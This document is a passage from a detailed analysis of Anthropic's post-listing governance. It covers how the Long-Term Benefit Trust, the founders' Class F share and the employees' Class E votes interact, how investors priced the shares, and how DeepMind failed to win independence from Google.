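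The Trust may not have full control over who fills that last seat. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls it "trickier" than the other three. Some reports say that the Trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to fill it, and that the founders are expected to control this committee. The prospectus cover mentions no such condition, but it says only that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for an exception.

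Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose board nominees, but Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company because the Trust elects most of its board. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee. That makes the reports about consent more troubling. If they are right, the Trust's own power over the board lets a founder help decide who fills the Trust's fourth seat. The Trust would then choose three directors freely but need the founders' agreement on the fourth, who gives it a majority.

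### The failsafe after listing

The earlier failsafe let a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops read Anthropic's charter, as amended in September 2026, and found nothing that would let stockholders override the Trust. Stockholders could turn the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trustees and supermajorities of several classes agreed. loops therefore inferred that the failsafe must be in the Trust Agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

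The listing structure lets employees vote through Class E shares, which Popular AI describes as carrying votes on "specified protections". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Someone who has pledged 10,000 shares would have about ten times as many votes as someone who has pledged 1,000, and a new employee who has pledged nothing would have hardly any.

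This weighting gives the most say to employees who have given the most away. They have less personal wealth tied to the share price than colleagues who kept everything, and they may have joined because of the mission. But many will care about the charities they have chosen, which receive more money if the share price rises. A pledge is therefore evidence of altruism, but not of willingness to accept a costly delay.

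The Class E votes also change the purpose of the failsafe. Fried and Reiter favoured it because investors could dismiss trustees who behaved unreasonably. After the listing, only the founders, who run the company, and the employees, who work for them, can do this. Trustees can still be dismissed, so they are less secure than the directors of the OpenAI Foundation. But they must avoid upsetting management and staff, and public investors who think the trustees have gone too far must rely on these insiders to remove them.

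### Could public investors vote the Trust out?

In June, before anyone outside Anthropic knew about the new share classes, the title of Gioino's article described Anthropic as selling "a safety mission Wall Street can veto". Under the rules known at the time, such a veto was possible but unlikely. Investors would have needed 85% of all voting stock, and many small holders of listed shares never vote. Otherwise, they would have needed approval from separate groups of stockholders, including the founders' own class.

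The claim was stronger over the long run. The first draft of the prospectus had no founder share, and the founders planned to give away most of their stock. With 2% of the company, they could no longer have blocked an 85% vote on their own. They might have kept some influence over the shares they donated, since Rijo found that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. Even so, it was reasonable to worry that the failsafe would gradually pass to large investment funds.

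The Class F and Class E shares remove that worry while they last. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, public investors can't vote the Trust out on their own, and the insiders don't need their votes to do so. The June claim may become relevant again when both classes expire. Libnanews says only that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. If those conditions give the decision to ordinary stockholders once the founders have gone, public investors could eventually have a veto, subject to any supermajority requirement.

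### What the prospectus warns buyers about

Lichtenberg quotes the warning in Anthropic's prospectus that Class A holders generally can't affect any stockholder vote or election of directors "regardless of how they vote". UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying CNBC, lists related risks. The structure may obstruct a merger, a takeover bid or an attempt to remove directors, even one that most investors would welcome. The interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may also differ from those of other shareholders.

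Other warnings concern forgone revenue. According to NDTV Profit, the warning about delayed or abandoned opportunities refers to harm to near-term shareholder value. The draft that The Straits Times described went further, saying that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and could lower the value of the Class A shares.

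Companies that defend restraint usually promise that it will pay off eventually. By including long-term interests in its draft, Anthropic told investors that some sacrifices might never pay off. In the discount formula, this corresponds to customers leaving permanently, which costs much more than a delay.

Still, such warnings protect the company from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence that it will make these sacrifices. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The document can both warn of these sacrifices and play them down, because a company selling shares has reason to reassure buyers in its description of the business and to alarm them in its list of risks.

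### An activist fund wants faster releases

Suppose an investment fund buys 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares after the listing and thinks the company is losing customers to OpenAI because it tests its models for too long. At most companies, a shareholder of that size could nominate its own board candidates, persuade other large funds to support them and pressure the directors into a compromise.

At Anthropic the fund has about 2.5% of the general votes, because all Class A shares together have only 49.9%. It proposes three candidates for the seats that the Trust doesn't fill. They lose even with the support of every other outside investor, because four founders vote the Class F share against them. If the founders could not agree, the candidates could win, but the Trust's four directors could still outvote the three new directors.

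A resolution demanding faster releases would fail in the same way. Even if it passed, it would probably be only advisory, because Delaware law puts the board in charge of managing the business.

So the founders win, as long as four of them agree. The fund still has some informal influence, because it can criticise the company in public or sell its shares. If others do the same, the falling price will hurt employees who hold stock, and they can leave or complain to the founders, whom they see every day.

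Google may have more influence over the pace of releases than any fund, even though its shares carry no votes. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Delaying a release for long could make Anthropic miss such targets and lose money it had planned to spend. Anthropic has enough cash to survive the loss, but its directors would have a financial reason to release the model, whatever the voting rules.

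### The trustees want a pause and the founders do not

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's management plans to release its model on Monday, but the trustees want six more months of tests. The trustees must work through the board, as they did before the listing. According to Popular AI, the prospectus explicitly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy.

The listing strengthened the Trust's position on the board in two ways. The founders now have their own seats, so the Trust could in principle have four directors who are independent of management. The September charter also dropped the clause that required approval from either the preferred stockholders' director or 61% of the board for certain decisions. loops suspected that the unpublished agreement with investors still gave that director some powers, but under the charter, four of seven votes should now be enough for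 those decisions.

If all four of the Trust's board seats are filled and those directors agree with the trustees, the directors can delay the release by four votes to three. The founders can't use the Class F share to remove these directors, because only the Trust can remove them.

With the fourth seat vacant, as it was in early October, the vote is three to three. The September charter let the chief executive break a tie, so if the listed company has kept that rule, Dario Amodei can release the model. The trustees could try to fill the seat before the vote, but if they need the nominating committee's consent, Daniela Amodei and her colleagues on the committee might refuse or delay it. The model could therefore be released because of a single vacancy, without anyone overruling the Trust.

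If the seat is full and the board votes to delay, the founders could still ask employees to join them in overruling the Trust. The difficulty would depend on the majority required within each group, but the employees' decision would matter a great deal. They might side with the trustees if the test results were alarming, since many of them work on safety and could judge the results better than most trustees. Or they might trust the founders, who hired them and know the model, over a development charity's director and a former central banker. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in November 2023, but they had seen no test results that might have changed their minds.

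The founders would probably win a long dispute if they stayed united and kept most of the employees on their side. The trustees' best hope is to persuade the employees with a clear warning. Delay could also help the trustees, because an override would presumably take longer than a board vote, leaving more time for testing. Even a founder who expects to win may prefer to wait six months rather than fight the Trust in public.

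The safety risk is that this dispute never starts. Trustees who expect the employees to support the founders may choose directors the founders like, and those directors may approve the release without visible conflict.

### The founders want a pause and shareholders sue

Now suppose the founders want the six-month delay and investors want the model on sale. The founders don't need a shareholder vote to delay the release. As managers, they can continue testing, and investors can't replace them.

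Some shareholders sue. They have no trouble meeting the $2 million threshold, but the decision to spend six months on extra tests of a model that has done something dangerous would easily meet the law's lenient standard for balancing decisions. Shareholders might instead claim that Anthropic misled them when it sold the shares, but Anthropic warned them in the prospectus about this kind of decision.

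They would have a better case if the founders gained something from the delay that other shareholders did not. Delaware courts review a controlling stockholder's decisions much more strictly in that situation. If a founder owned part of a rival that profited from Anthropic's absence, for example, the court might ask whether the delay was fair to everyone else. But an ordinary safety delay costs the founders money too. If it lowered Anthropic's value by $10 billion, the seven of them would lose about $1 billion on their present stake.

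That argument will weaken as the founders give their shares away. With 2% of the company, they would lose only $200 million of the $10 billion, and other investors would bear nearly all of the rest. The delay would still be legal, because a small stake is not a conflict of interest, but investors can rely less and less on the founders' own wealth to limit how much the founders sacrifice.

The founders would therefore almost certainly win in court, and only the Trust could overrule them. Its purpose includes stockholders' financial interests, so its four directors could conclude that a delay had become excessive and order the release, or look for a new chief executive. Public shareholders who think the founders are too cautious would have to persuade trustees they didn't choose and can't remove.

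### Most of the founders have left

If only two founders still belong to Founder LLC in 2040, the Class F share lapses after the waiting periods, and the Class E shares expire with it. The Trust keeps its Class T share, so it still elects most of the board.

Public shareholders can elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, and they can vote down a merger or charter amendment that the board proposes. They can't initiate either change themselves, because Delaware law requires the board to propose it first.

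Public shareholders also can't replace their own directors quickly. The Standard reports that once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. If the three ordinary seats fall into different groups, an investor who wants all of them must win elections in three successive years. Delaware law normally protects directors on such a board from removal before their terms end, unless they have done something seriously wrong. Even if the investor won all three seats, the Trust would still have four.

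The Trust would therefore win most disputes in 2040. It would also be harder to overrule than it is now, since the founders and employees who could have done so together would no longer have the votes. Mowshowitz agrees that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees who take over would have to know when a model is dangerous, possibly without founders or safety-minded managers to tell them.

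Anthropic has also planned for the Trust losing its power. According to The Standard, if the Class T share went to someone who didn't share the mission, the company's rules would still bind directors to its public benefit provisions. This protection is much weaker than the Trust, because the balancing duty permits caution but doesn't require it.

### Whether founder control protects the mission

The best argument for the Class F share is that it deals with the pressure Hart and Zingales described. A bidder can't buy Anthropic by offering small shareholders a premium, because the founders can refuse for all shareholders. Directors who want to keep their seats therefore gain nothing by dropping the company's scruples before a bid. The founders have also already accepted some costs, as when they refused the Pentagon's demand. By pledging most of their wealth to charity, they have made a high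 share price less important to themselves.

Power at Anthropic is also less concentrated than at many founder-controlled companies. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. An Anthropic chief executive who wanted to rush out a dangerous model and avoid any challenge from shareholders would need the support of three other founders. But all seven founders have worked together for years, and the other six may find it difficult to oppose a chief executive who is their friend or brother.

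Founder control is common enough that investors have grown used to it. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors seem willing to tolerate founder control when they want the shares badly enough. The returns are poor evidence that founder control improves performance, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes.

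The case against the Class F share is that it gives the founders much more power relative to the Trust, which was supposed to check them. Anthropic created the Trust so that some directors would answer to people who neither owned nor ran the company. The founders now run the company, elect three of its directors, hold a seat on the committee that nominates directors, and can overrule the trustees with the employees' help. They may use that power to release a model as easily as to hold one back.

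Anthropic could have protected the Trust from investors without weakening it, even if investors were the greater danger and the founders have earned some trust, as supporters might argue. It could have given the founders 50.1% of the general votes, which is enough to stop a hostile takeover, and required the trustees' own consent for any change to their powers. Nobody could then have removed bad trustees, which is the danger Fried and Reiter emphasise. Anthropic chose to let insiders remove them. This is sensible if the trustees are more likely than the founders to make a serious mistake, but harmful if the founders come under more pressure to release models too early.

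The founders probably do face more of that pressure. They must pay for the company's computing contracts, retain several thousand employees who own shares, and stay ahead of OpenAI. The trustees have none of these worries. Management dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026 because rivals were moving quickly. If competition pushes the founders further in that direction, the Class F share will protect their decision from shareholders who want more caution as well as from those who want less.

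## How investors priced Anthropic

Anthropic sold its Class A shares to the public at $83. They opened on Nasdaq at $111.50 on 19 November 2026, fell below the offer price within four trading days and rose above $120 two weeks after the listing. The founders' votes and the Trust's powers didn't change during this period, so they can't explain much of the movement. They may still have lowered the share price throughout, but that effect is much harder to detect.

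### The price history on one share count

Published valuations of Anthropic can differ by $400 billion at the same share price because they use different share counts. A fully diluted valuation multiplies the price by all existing shares plus those that options, employee awards and convertible securities would create. The other common measure uses only existing shares. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion fully diluted and $1.1 trillion on existing shares, according to The Tech Portal. For the first day's close, Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day* uses the fully diluted count, while FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026) gives $1.28 trillion.

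The larger figures imply about 18 billion shares. On that count, the history from the offering onwards is as follows, with two earlier valuations for comparison:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Price per share | Fully diluted valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Series H, the last private funding round | – | $965 billion |
| Early October | Valuation under discussion | About $111 | $2 trillion |
| 10 November | First price range | $70 to $78 | $1.26 to $1.40 trillion |
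| 18 November | Offer price | $83 | $1.49 trillion |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November | First close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |
| 24 November | First close below the offer price | $81.91 | $1.47 trillion |
| Week of 23 November | Lowest trade | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion |
| 27 November | Close | $91.88 | $1.65 trillion |
| 30 November | Close | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion |
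| 3 December | Highest trade of the day | $123.20 | $2.22 trillion |

*Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) gives the Series H valuation. That valuation is roughly comparable with the later figures because private rounds usually count options too. The rise to $1.49 trillion overstates what earlier investors gained, because about $105 billion of the increase was money the company had just raised. Excluding that money, Anthropic's value rose by about 44% in six months.

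Nobody is known to have bought shares at the $2 trillion valuation discussed in the autumn. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) warned that this valuation depended on projections of $200 billion in revenue. The first price range was about a third below $2 trillion. The prospectus, which Anthropic published on 26 October with a full account of the founders' control, may have lowered the range, but so may the fall in AI stocks during those weeks and the third-quarter operating loss that Anthropic reported on 2 November. Banks also often start with a low range so that they can raise it later.

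Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion. Investors ordered more than $500 billion of shares, about six times that amount, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Anthropic increased the number of shares on sale from 825 million to 980 million and still charged more than the top of its price range. The orders exaggerate demand, because funds commonly order more than they want in a popular offering, expecting to receive only part of it. Still, the founders' votes did not drive away enough buyers to endanger the sale.

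At the same time, seven technology companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* names them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. They paid $83 a share for non-voting Class N shares, the same price the public paid for voting shares, according to Finanzen.net's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026).

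So the buyers apparently put no value on a vote, which makes sense because Class A votes have little influence and Class N shares usually become Class A on resale. But both classes lose the same amount if the directors hold back a product, so a governance discount would lower both prices equally and wouldn't show up in a comparison between them. Most of the seven companies also sell chips or computing capacity that Anthropic needs, which gave them other reasons to invest.

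The shares were volatile from the start. On the first day they closed well below their opening price, while the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 both fell by more than 2%. They fell again on 23 November, even though the Nasdaq had its best day since April 2025 after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive. The next day they lost 6.5%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. They recovered just as fast, and Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* reports the new high of 3 December. CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* reports a slightly higher price of $125 in overnight trading, which values the company at $2.25 trillion on the same share count.

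### What analysts said about governance

Damodaran, who had called the structure "a value discounter", was the harshest of the well-known critics. He wrote on his blog that being a benefit corporation gave Anthropic "legal license to do pretty much whatever it wants with your money", according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Values Anthropic At Under $1.5 Trillion*. In a podcast around the time of the listing, he described the governance as "designed in hell for shareholders".

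His model contains no separate deduction for any of this, including the chance that Anthropic's own directors might refuse to sell something. Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* lists three main assumptions behind his $1.475 trillion valuation, besides the cost of capital: revenue of $1 trillion by 2036, an operating margin of 27.5%, and $3 of extra revenue for each dollar invested. Financial Express explains that he expected three-quarters of revenue to come from premium models with a margin of about 40% and the rest from cheap models at 10%, which gives an overall margin of 32.5%. He then lowered the margin to 27.5% to account for regulation, a 15% cut in operating profit.

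Damodaran later lowered his estimate to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share. Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share* attributes the cut to higher computing costs and a heavier burden of regulation. Investors who paid $83 paid 8% more than his estimate, which valued Anthropic as if it had no governance problem. Applying the 16.7% discount from the earlier example of a permanent loss would have lowered the estimate to $64. Damodaran said he wanted to buy at a meaningful discount to his estimate, and governance may be part of the reason, but he didn't say how large a part.

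A deduction of that size would be small compared with his uncertainty about the business. In his worst case, revenue reaches only $200 billion and the company is worth minus $373 billion, so the shares are worthless. In his best case, the company is worth $4.04 trillion.

Other analysts disagreed almost as widely. The Tech Portal reports a fair value of $92 from Morningstar and a two-year target of $155 from Melius Research. A target is a forecast of a future price, so it has to be discounted for comparison with today's price. At 10% a year, $155 in two years is worth $128 now. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists targets of $120 from Wedbush and $300 from Arete Research, and gives an average of $149.72. An analyst could deduct a sixth for governance and still be well within this range.

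PitchBook came closest to putting a number on governance itself when it gave Anthropic a score of 8.0 in June. It expected the prospectus to settle, among other things, whether Dario and Daniela Amodei would get founder control and whether the Trust would keep its status. Under the prospectus, all seven founders hold control together and the Trust remains. By PitchBook's reasoning, founder control should probably lower the score, but no formula converts PitchBook's points into dollars per share.

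When the shares slumped in November, the analysts quoted in Hindustan Times mostly blamed factors other than Anthropic's corporate structure. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought that Anthropic had raised too much money at too high a price, and others pointed to interest rates, cheaper rivals and doubts about AI spending in general. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* does not include governance among the main risks, which it lists as insider selling, competition from open-weight models (which users can download and adapt) and a slowdown in building data centres.

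A change of mood about AI explains both the slump and the recovery in Anthropic's shares better than the argument Brannon (2026) made in *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers*. He argued in May that stock markets tolerate investors' lack of control when cash flows are undeniable and tend to punish it quickly when they are not. Anthropic did report an operating loss shortly before its shares fell, which fits his argument. But the shares recovered within days, before the company had published any new results and while the founders were still in control.

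Governance could also raise the price if it helps Anthropic keep customers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said that one of the main hurdles for a company like Anthropic is maintaining enough trust and accuracy that people keep using its models. He did not connect this with the Trust, and customers may care more about whether Claude works than about who elects the directors.

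Index funds that track an index containing Anthropic will generally buy its shares, whatever their managers think of its governance or the founders' votes. Nasdaq decided to add Anthropic to the Nasdaq-100 under a fast-entry rule for new listings, and MSCI, another index provider, decided to add it to its global indexes. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares offered by the end of the year, or up to about $24 billion at the offer price, The Korea Times reports.

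### Anthropic's value compared with its revenue

The amended prospectus put third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, slightly more than earlier reports. Four times that is $67.8 billion, so at $1.5 trillion investors paid about 22 times annualised revenue. The result depends heavily on the date of the revenue figure. MarketBeat cites an annualised figure of $81 billion for the end of October, which lowers the multiple to 18.5:

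| Company and date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2026 | $852 billion | $25 billion | 34 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| Anthropic at its offer price, third-quarter revenue | $1.5 trillion | $67.8 billion | 22 |
| Anthropic at its offer price, end-October revenue | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 18.5 |

OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's May figures come from INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch* (2026). OpenAI's are older, and INDmoney cautions that differences between gross and net accounting distort the comparison. The figures also don't fit well with the idea that mission control lowers a company's value. OpenAI has a mission controller too, and its investors have no failsafe, so by Fried and Reiter's argument it should carry the larger governance discount. Yet its multiple was much higher than Anthropic's.

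Comparing Anthropic's own multiple in May and November avoids some of these problems. Between those months, the founders acquired 50.1% of the general votes, and the public learned how the new structure worked. If investors had strongly objected to this, the multiple should have fallen. It went from 20.5 to 22 or 18.5, depending on the revenue figure used. The lower figure is a fall of only 10%, during months when Anthropic's growth was slowing and AI stocks were losing value.

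Few listed companies can serve as a benchmark. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese AI developers listed in Hong Kong, have no equivalent of the Trust, but they are tiny compared with Anthropic. When a company has little revenue, investors are paying almost entirely for what they hope it will become, so its multiple can change enormously without any change in governance.

In the spring, Tunguz's *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months* compared the valuations of Anthropic and American software companies as multiples of the revenue he expected over the next 12 months. He put Anthropic at 17 times that revenue, Cloudflare at 23 and the data analysis company Palantir at 49. He attributed Anthropic's lower multiple partly to its need for capital and its uncertain profits. Palantir's founders also have special shares, which give them almost half the votes however little of the company they own.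 A company with entrenched founders can evidently still have a very high multiple, at least if it needs less capital than Anthropic.

Nobody can infer a governance discount from these gaps, mainly because Anthropic's revenue is growing so fast. It grew by 47% in the third quarter. At that pace, revenue rises by 20% in about six weeks, which lowers the multiple by 16.7% if the share price stays the same. An analyst using a six-week-old revenue figure would therefore make an error as large as the whole discount in the permanent-loss example.

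Margins cause a similar problem. At 22 times revenue, investors are paying 55 times operating profit if the operating margin turns out to be 40%, but 220 times if it turns out to be 10%. Anthropic's recent results give little guidance about its future margin. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Sacra calculates that revenue fell from 2.08 times computing costs to 1.72 times in one quarter.

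The multiple also leaves out the computing contracts. Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due within 12 months, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The amount due within 12 months is more than four times third-quarter revenue. Damodaran treated the computing leases as nearly $500 billion of debt. Adding that debt to the value of the shares raises the multiple from 22 to about 29. A company that owned its data centres would need no such adjustment, so comparing the two by share value alone would make Anthropic look cheaper than it is.

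Finally, few shares were for sale. The offering's 980 million shares were about 7.5% of the total. Most other holders had to wait up to 180 days before selling, and the founders and other large holders up to a year, although some employees could sell a little at once. When so few shares trade, the most enthusiastic investors can set the price. Investors who think the governance is terrible usually don't buy, and without shares to sell they can do little to push the price down. More shares become available as these restrictions end, including up to 303 million on 15 December, so the price may come to reflect a wider range of opinions.

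### What happened to the price after safety news

Anthropic had no stock market price when it paused some of its training in the summer or when Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development on 12 September. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are a poor substitute, partly because few large investors use them. On 6 September, Polymarket bettors gave a roughly 60% chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion after its first day of trading, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The bettors were still optimistic a week after Anthropic disclosed its training pauses, but a bet on one threshold can't show whether the pauses lowered their estimate of the company's value by 5%.

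People were still discussing the $2 trillion figure in early October, after the September essay. But the essay contained no promise to slow down alone, so investors had little reason to lower their estimates.

Trading in private shares gives some evidence of how investors reacted to the prospectus. Nasdaq Private Market, where investors trade shares in unlisted companies, valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion around the time the prospectus came out. Three weeks later, the offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion, after buyers had time to read about the Class F share and the risk that Anthropic would abandon opportunities. The two valuations aren't strictly comparable, because private shares are hard to sell, which lowers their price, and trade too infrequently to show what investors thought on a particular day.

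Better evidence came eleven days after the listing, on Monday 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment with human values, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. No incident had prompted the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said the delay would continue if he was not satisfied by January.

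Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but AI stocks in general were recovering. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* reports that the Nasdaq rose 1.45%, Alphabet (Google's owner) more than 7%, and CoreWeave (which rents out computing power for AI) almost 9%.

An event study normally draws on months of earlier prices, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before it announced a delay that sounded costly. In those six days they did not move consistently with the market. On 23 November they fell while the Nasdaq soared, and the next day they fell more than four times as much as the Nasdaq. Applying the ratio from 24 November gives an expected rise of about 6% on the day of the announcement, and using CoreWeave's gain instead gives 9%. Anthropic's shares rose at least 7 percentage points more than either estimate.

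The announcement may not have caused the extra rise. MarketBeat mentions two other pieces of good news that day, an analyst's forecast of higher revenue and the expected purchases by MSCI index funds. The delay was also hard to classify. One of MarketBeat's automated bulletins labels it negative for the shares, while another, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, labels it neutral. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, cites the investment site Motley Fool's view that Amodei's essay was not driving the price. It adds that investors seemed relieved by the delay because it eased their fears of a regulatory backlash.

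The delay itself may also have cost little. If every dollar Anthropic will ever earn arrived six weeks late, its value at a 10% discount rate would fall by about 1.1%, or $1 a share. The true cost should be lower, since Claude remained on sale and only the next model would be late. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, so postponing a large training run may have freed some for paying customers. A loss of $1 a share would be hard to detect in a stock that had moved by $6 or more on several recent days.

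Investors evidently didn't expect Anthropic to permanently lose many customers to rivals, since that expectation would have been visible in the share price. If they had thought the delay would destroy 10% of Anthropic's value, other news would have had to raise the shares by 29% to produce the rise that occurred. Nothing else that happened on 30 November seems important enough to have done that.

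The reaction is weaker evidence of how investors view the Trust, because accounts of the decision credit Amodei and the company and mention no vote by the trustees. Investors who trust management to choose affordable delays might react quite differently if directors imposed one that management opposed.

### Is there a governance discount?

Perhaps investors apply no discount for governance. The shares sold above their price range and above Damodaran's estimate, and they rose on the day of the training delay. The multiple of revenue hardly changed when the founders took control. This evidence makes a very large discount unlikely. If governance had halved the offer price, Anthropic without its structure would have been worth $166 a share, or $3 trillion. Arete's target was higher, but it was an exception.

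Anthropic's growth could still be hiding a discount of ordinary size. Taking 16.7% off a share worth about $100 gives the offer price, and $100 is well within the range analysts thought reasonable. Strong demand doesn't rule this out, because investors who badly want a share might want it even more if it came with control. If growth is hiding a discount, the discount should become easier to see as growth slows, more shares go on sale and OpenAI lists as a comparison.

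Investors may also accept that the structure allows large sacrifices but doubt that it will ever force one. In the discount formula, this doubt means a very small $h$. If they see only a 1% chance each year that Anthropic permanently loses half its business this way, the discount is 4.5%, and without it the shares would have sold for about $87 instead of $83. Such doubts would be reasonable, since the trustees have never publicly overruled management.

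This third explanation fits the evidence slightly better than the others. It explains why analysts who condemn the structure leave it out of their models, and why the shares rose despite a six-week delay. The same prices could also reflect a hidden discount of 10% or 20%, but then one might expect more of the people explaining the November slump to have mentioned governance.

Even if the Trust openly defied shareholders, the fall in the share price might not show how likely investors had thought this was. If the directors permanently gave up half the business, the shares would fall by 50% if investors had thought this impossible and by 40% if they had expected a 5% chance of it each year. The stock is so volatile that it would be hard to tell these two cases apart. Unexpected news that the founders and employees had abolished the Trust's powers would give a better measurement. The shares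 should then rise by about 5% if the Trust had caused a discount of 4.5%, and by 20% if the discount had been 16.7%. They might also fall, if customers and staff had valued the Trust more than investors feared it.

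## DeepMind and xAI: laboratories whose separate structures did not last

An AI laboratory that has no mission body and already belongs to a listed company would be a useful comparison for Anthropic's share price. The two obvious candidates are DeepMind, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and is owned by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a separate structure and never got it. xAI had a weak one and dropped it after about fourteen months.

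### DeepMind's bargain with Google

DeepMind began in London in 2010. According to *DeepMind and Google*, an early funding round raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Peter Thiel, an investor who worried that advanced AI would take too long to arrive. Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014, and the early investors earned a 5,000% return.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, spent much of 2013 negotiating terms with Google. DeepMind would operate as a separate entity within Google, and Google promised an ethics board to oversee the use of its technology.

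These promises were hard to enforce. Once Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, it could choose DeepMind's directors and set its budget. The founders had become Google employees, and a subsidiary rarely sues its owner. They had sold the whole company before trying to get control back, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its subsidiary before anyone invested, and Anthropic included an early version of the Trust in its first large funding round.

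DeepMind's managers negotiated with Google for years. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that lists two of the options they proposed. One was a partial spin-out, in which Google would presumably have kept some shares in the separate company. The other was a legal structure that nonprofits use. In Britain this is often a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders, so nobody can take it over by buying shares. According to The Verge Today, the founders wanted a separate structure because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

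In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks had ended without an agreement. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Such a board may well catch mistakes, but if DeepMind's researchers wanted six more months to test a model and Google wanted to start selling it, the executives would be judging a dispute in which their employer had a stake.

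### Why Google had little reason to agree

Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted a commercial return. The founders were asking Google to keep funding the lab while giving up some control over the results.

The founders' request for independence was especially unattractive to a parent company because they wanted it most if DeepMind succeeded. As an example with invented figures, suppose a parent expects to spend $5 billion on a laboratory that has a 10% chance of producing AI worth $100 billion. Ignoring the time value of money, the expected payoff is $10 billion, twice the cost. If an independent board would withhold half of the AI's value for safety, the expected payoff falls to $5 billion and the parent expects no profit. OpenAI's profit cap weakened the incentive to invest in much the same way, but its investors agreed to the cap before investing.

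Pressure from public shareholders does not fully explain why Alphabet kept control of DeepMind. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, held most of Alphabet's votes through special shares, so other investors could not have replaced the board for being generous to DeepMind. The founders were free to accept a worse deal for the sake of safety.

DeepMind's managers could have threatened to resign, but Google would have kept the models and computers, and the managers would have needed another backer willing to cover similar losses. OpenAI's staff had such a backer in Microsoft when they threatened to leave in 2023.

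The consequences became clearer in 2026. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the resignation of Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher. Turner said he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US military use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The post argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen.

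Anthropic had refused a similar demand from the Pentagon that February. Its managers apparently made that decision without the Trust, so the contrast doesn't prove that a mission body would have changed Google's answer. But because DeepMind was a subsidiary, its managers could at most object to their parent company's decision, whereas Anthropic's could turn down the contract themselves.

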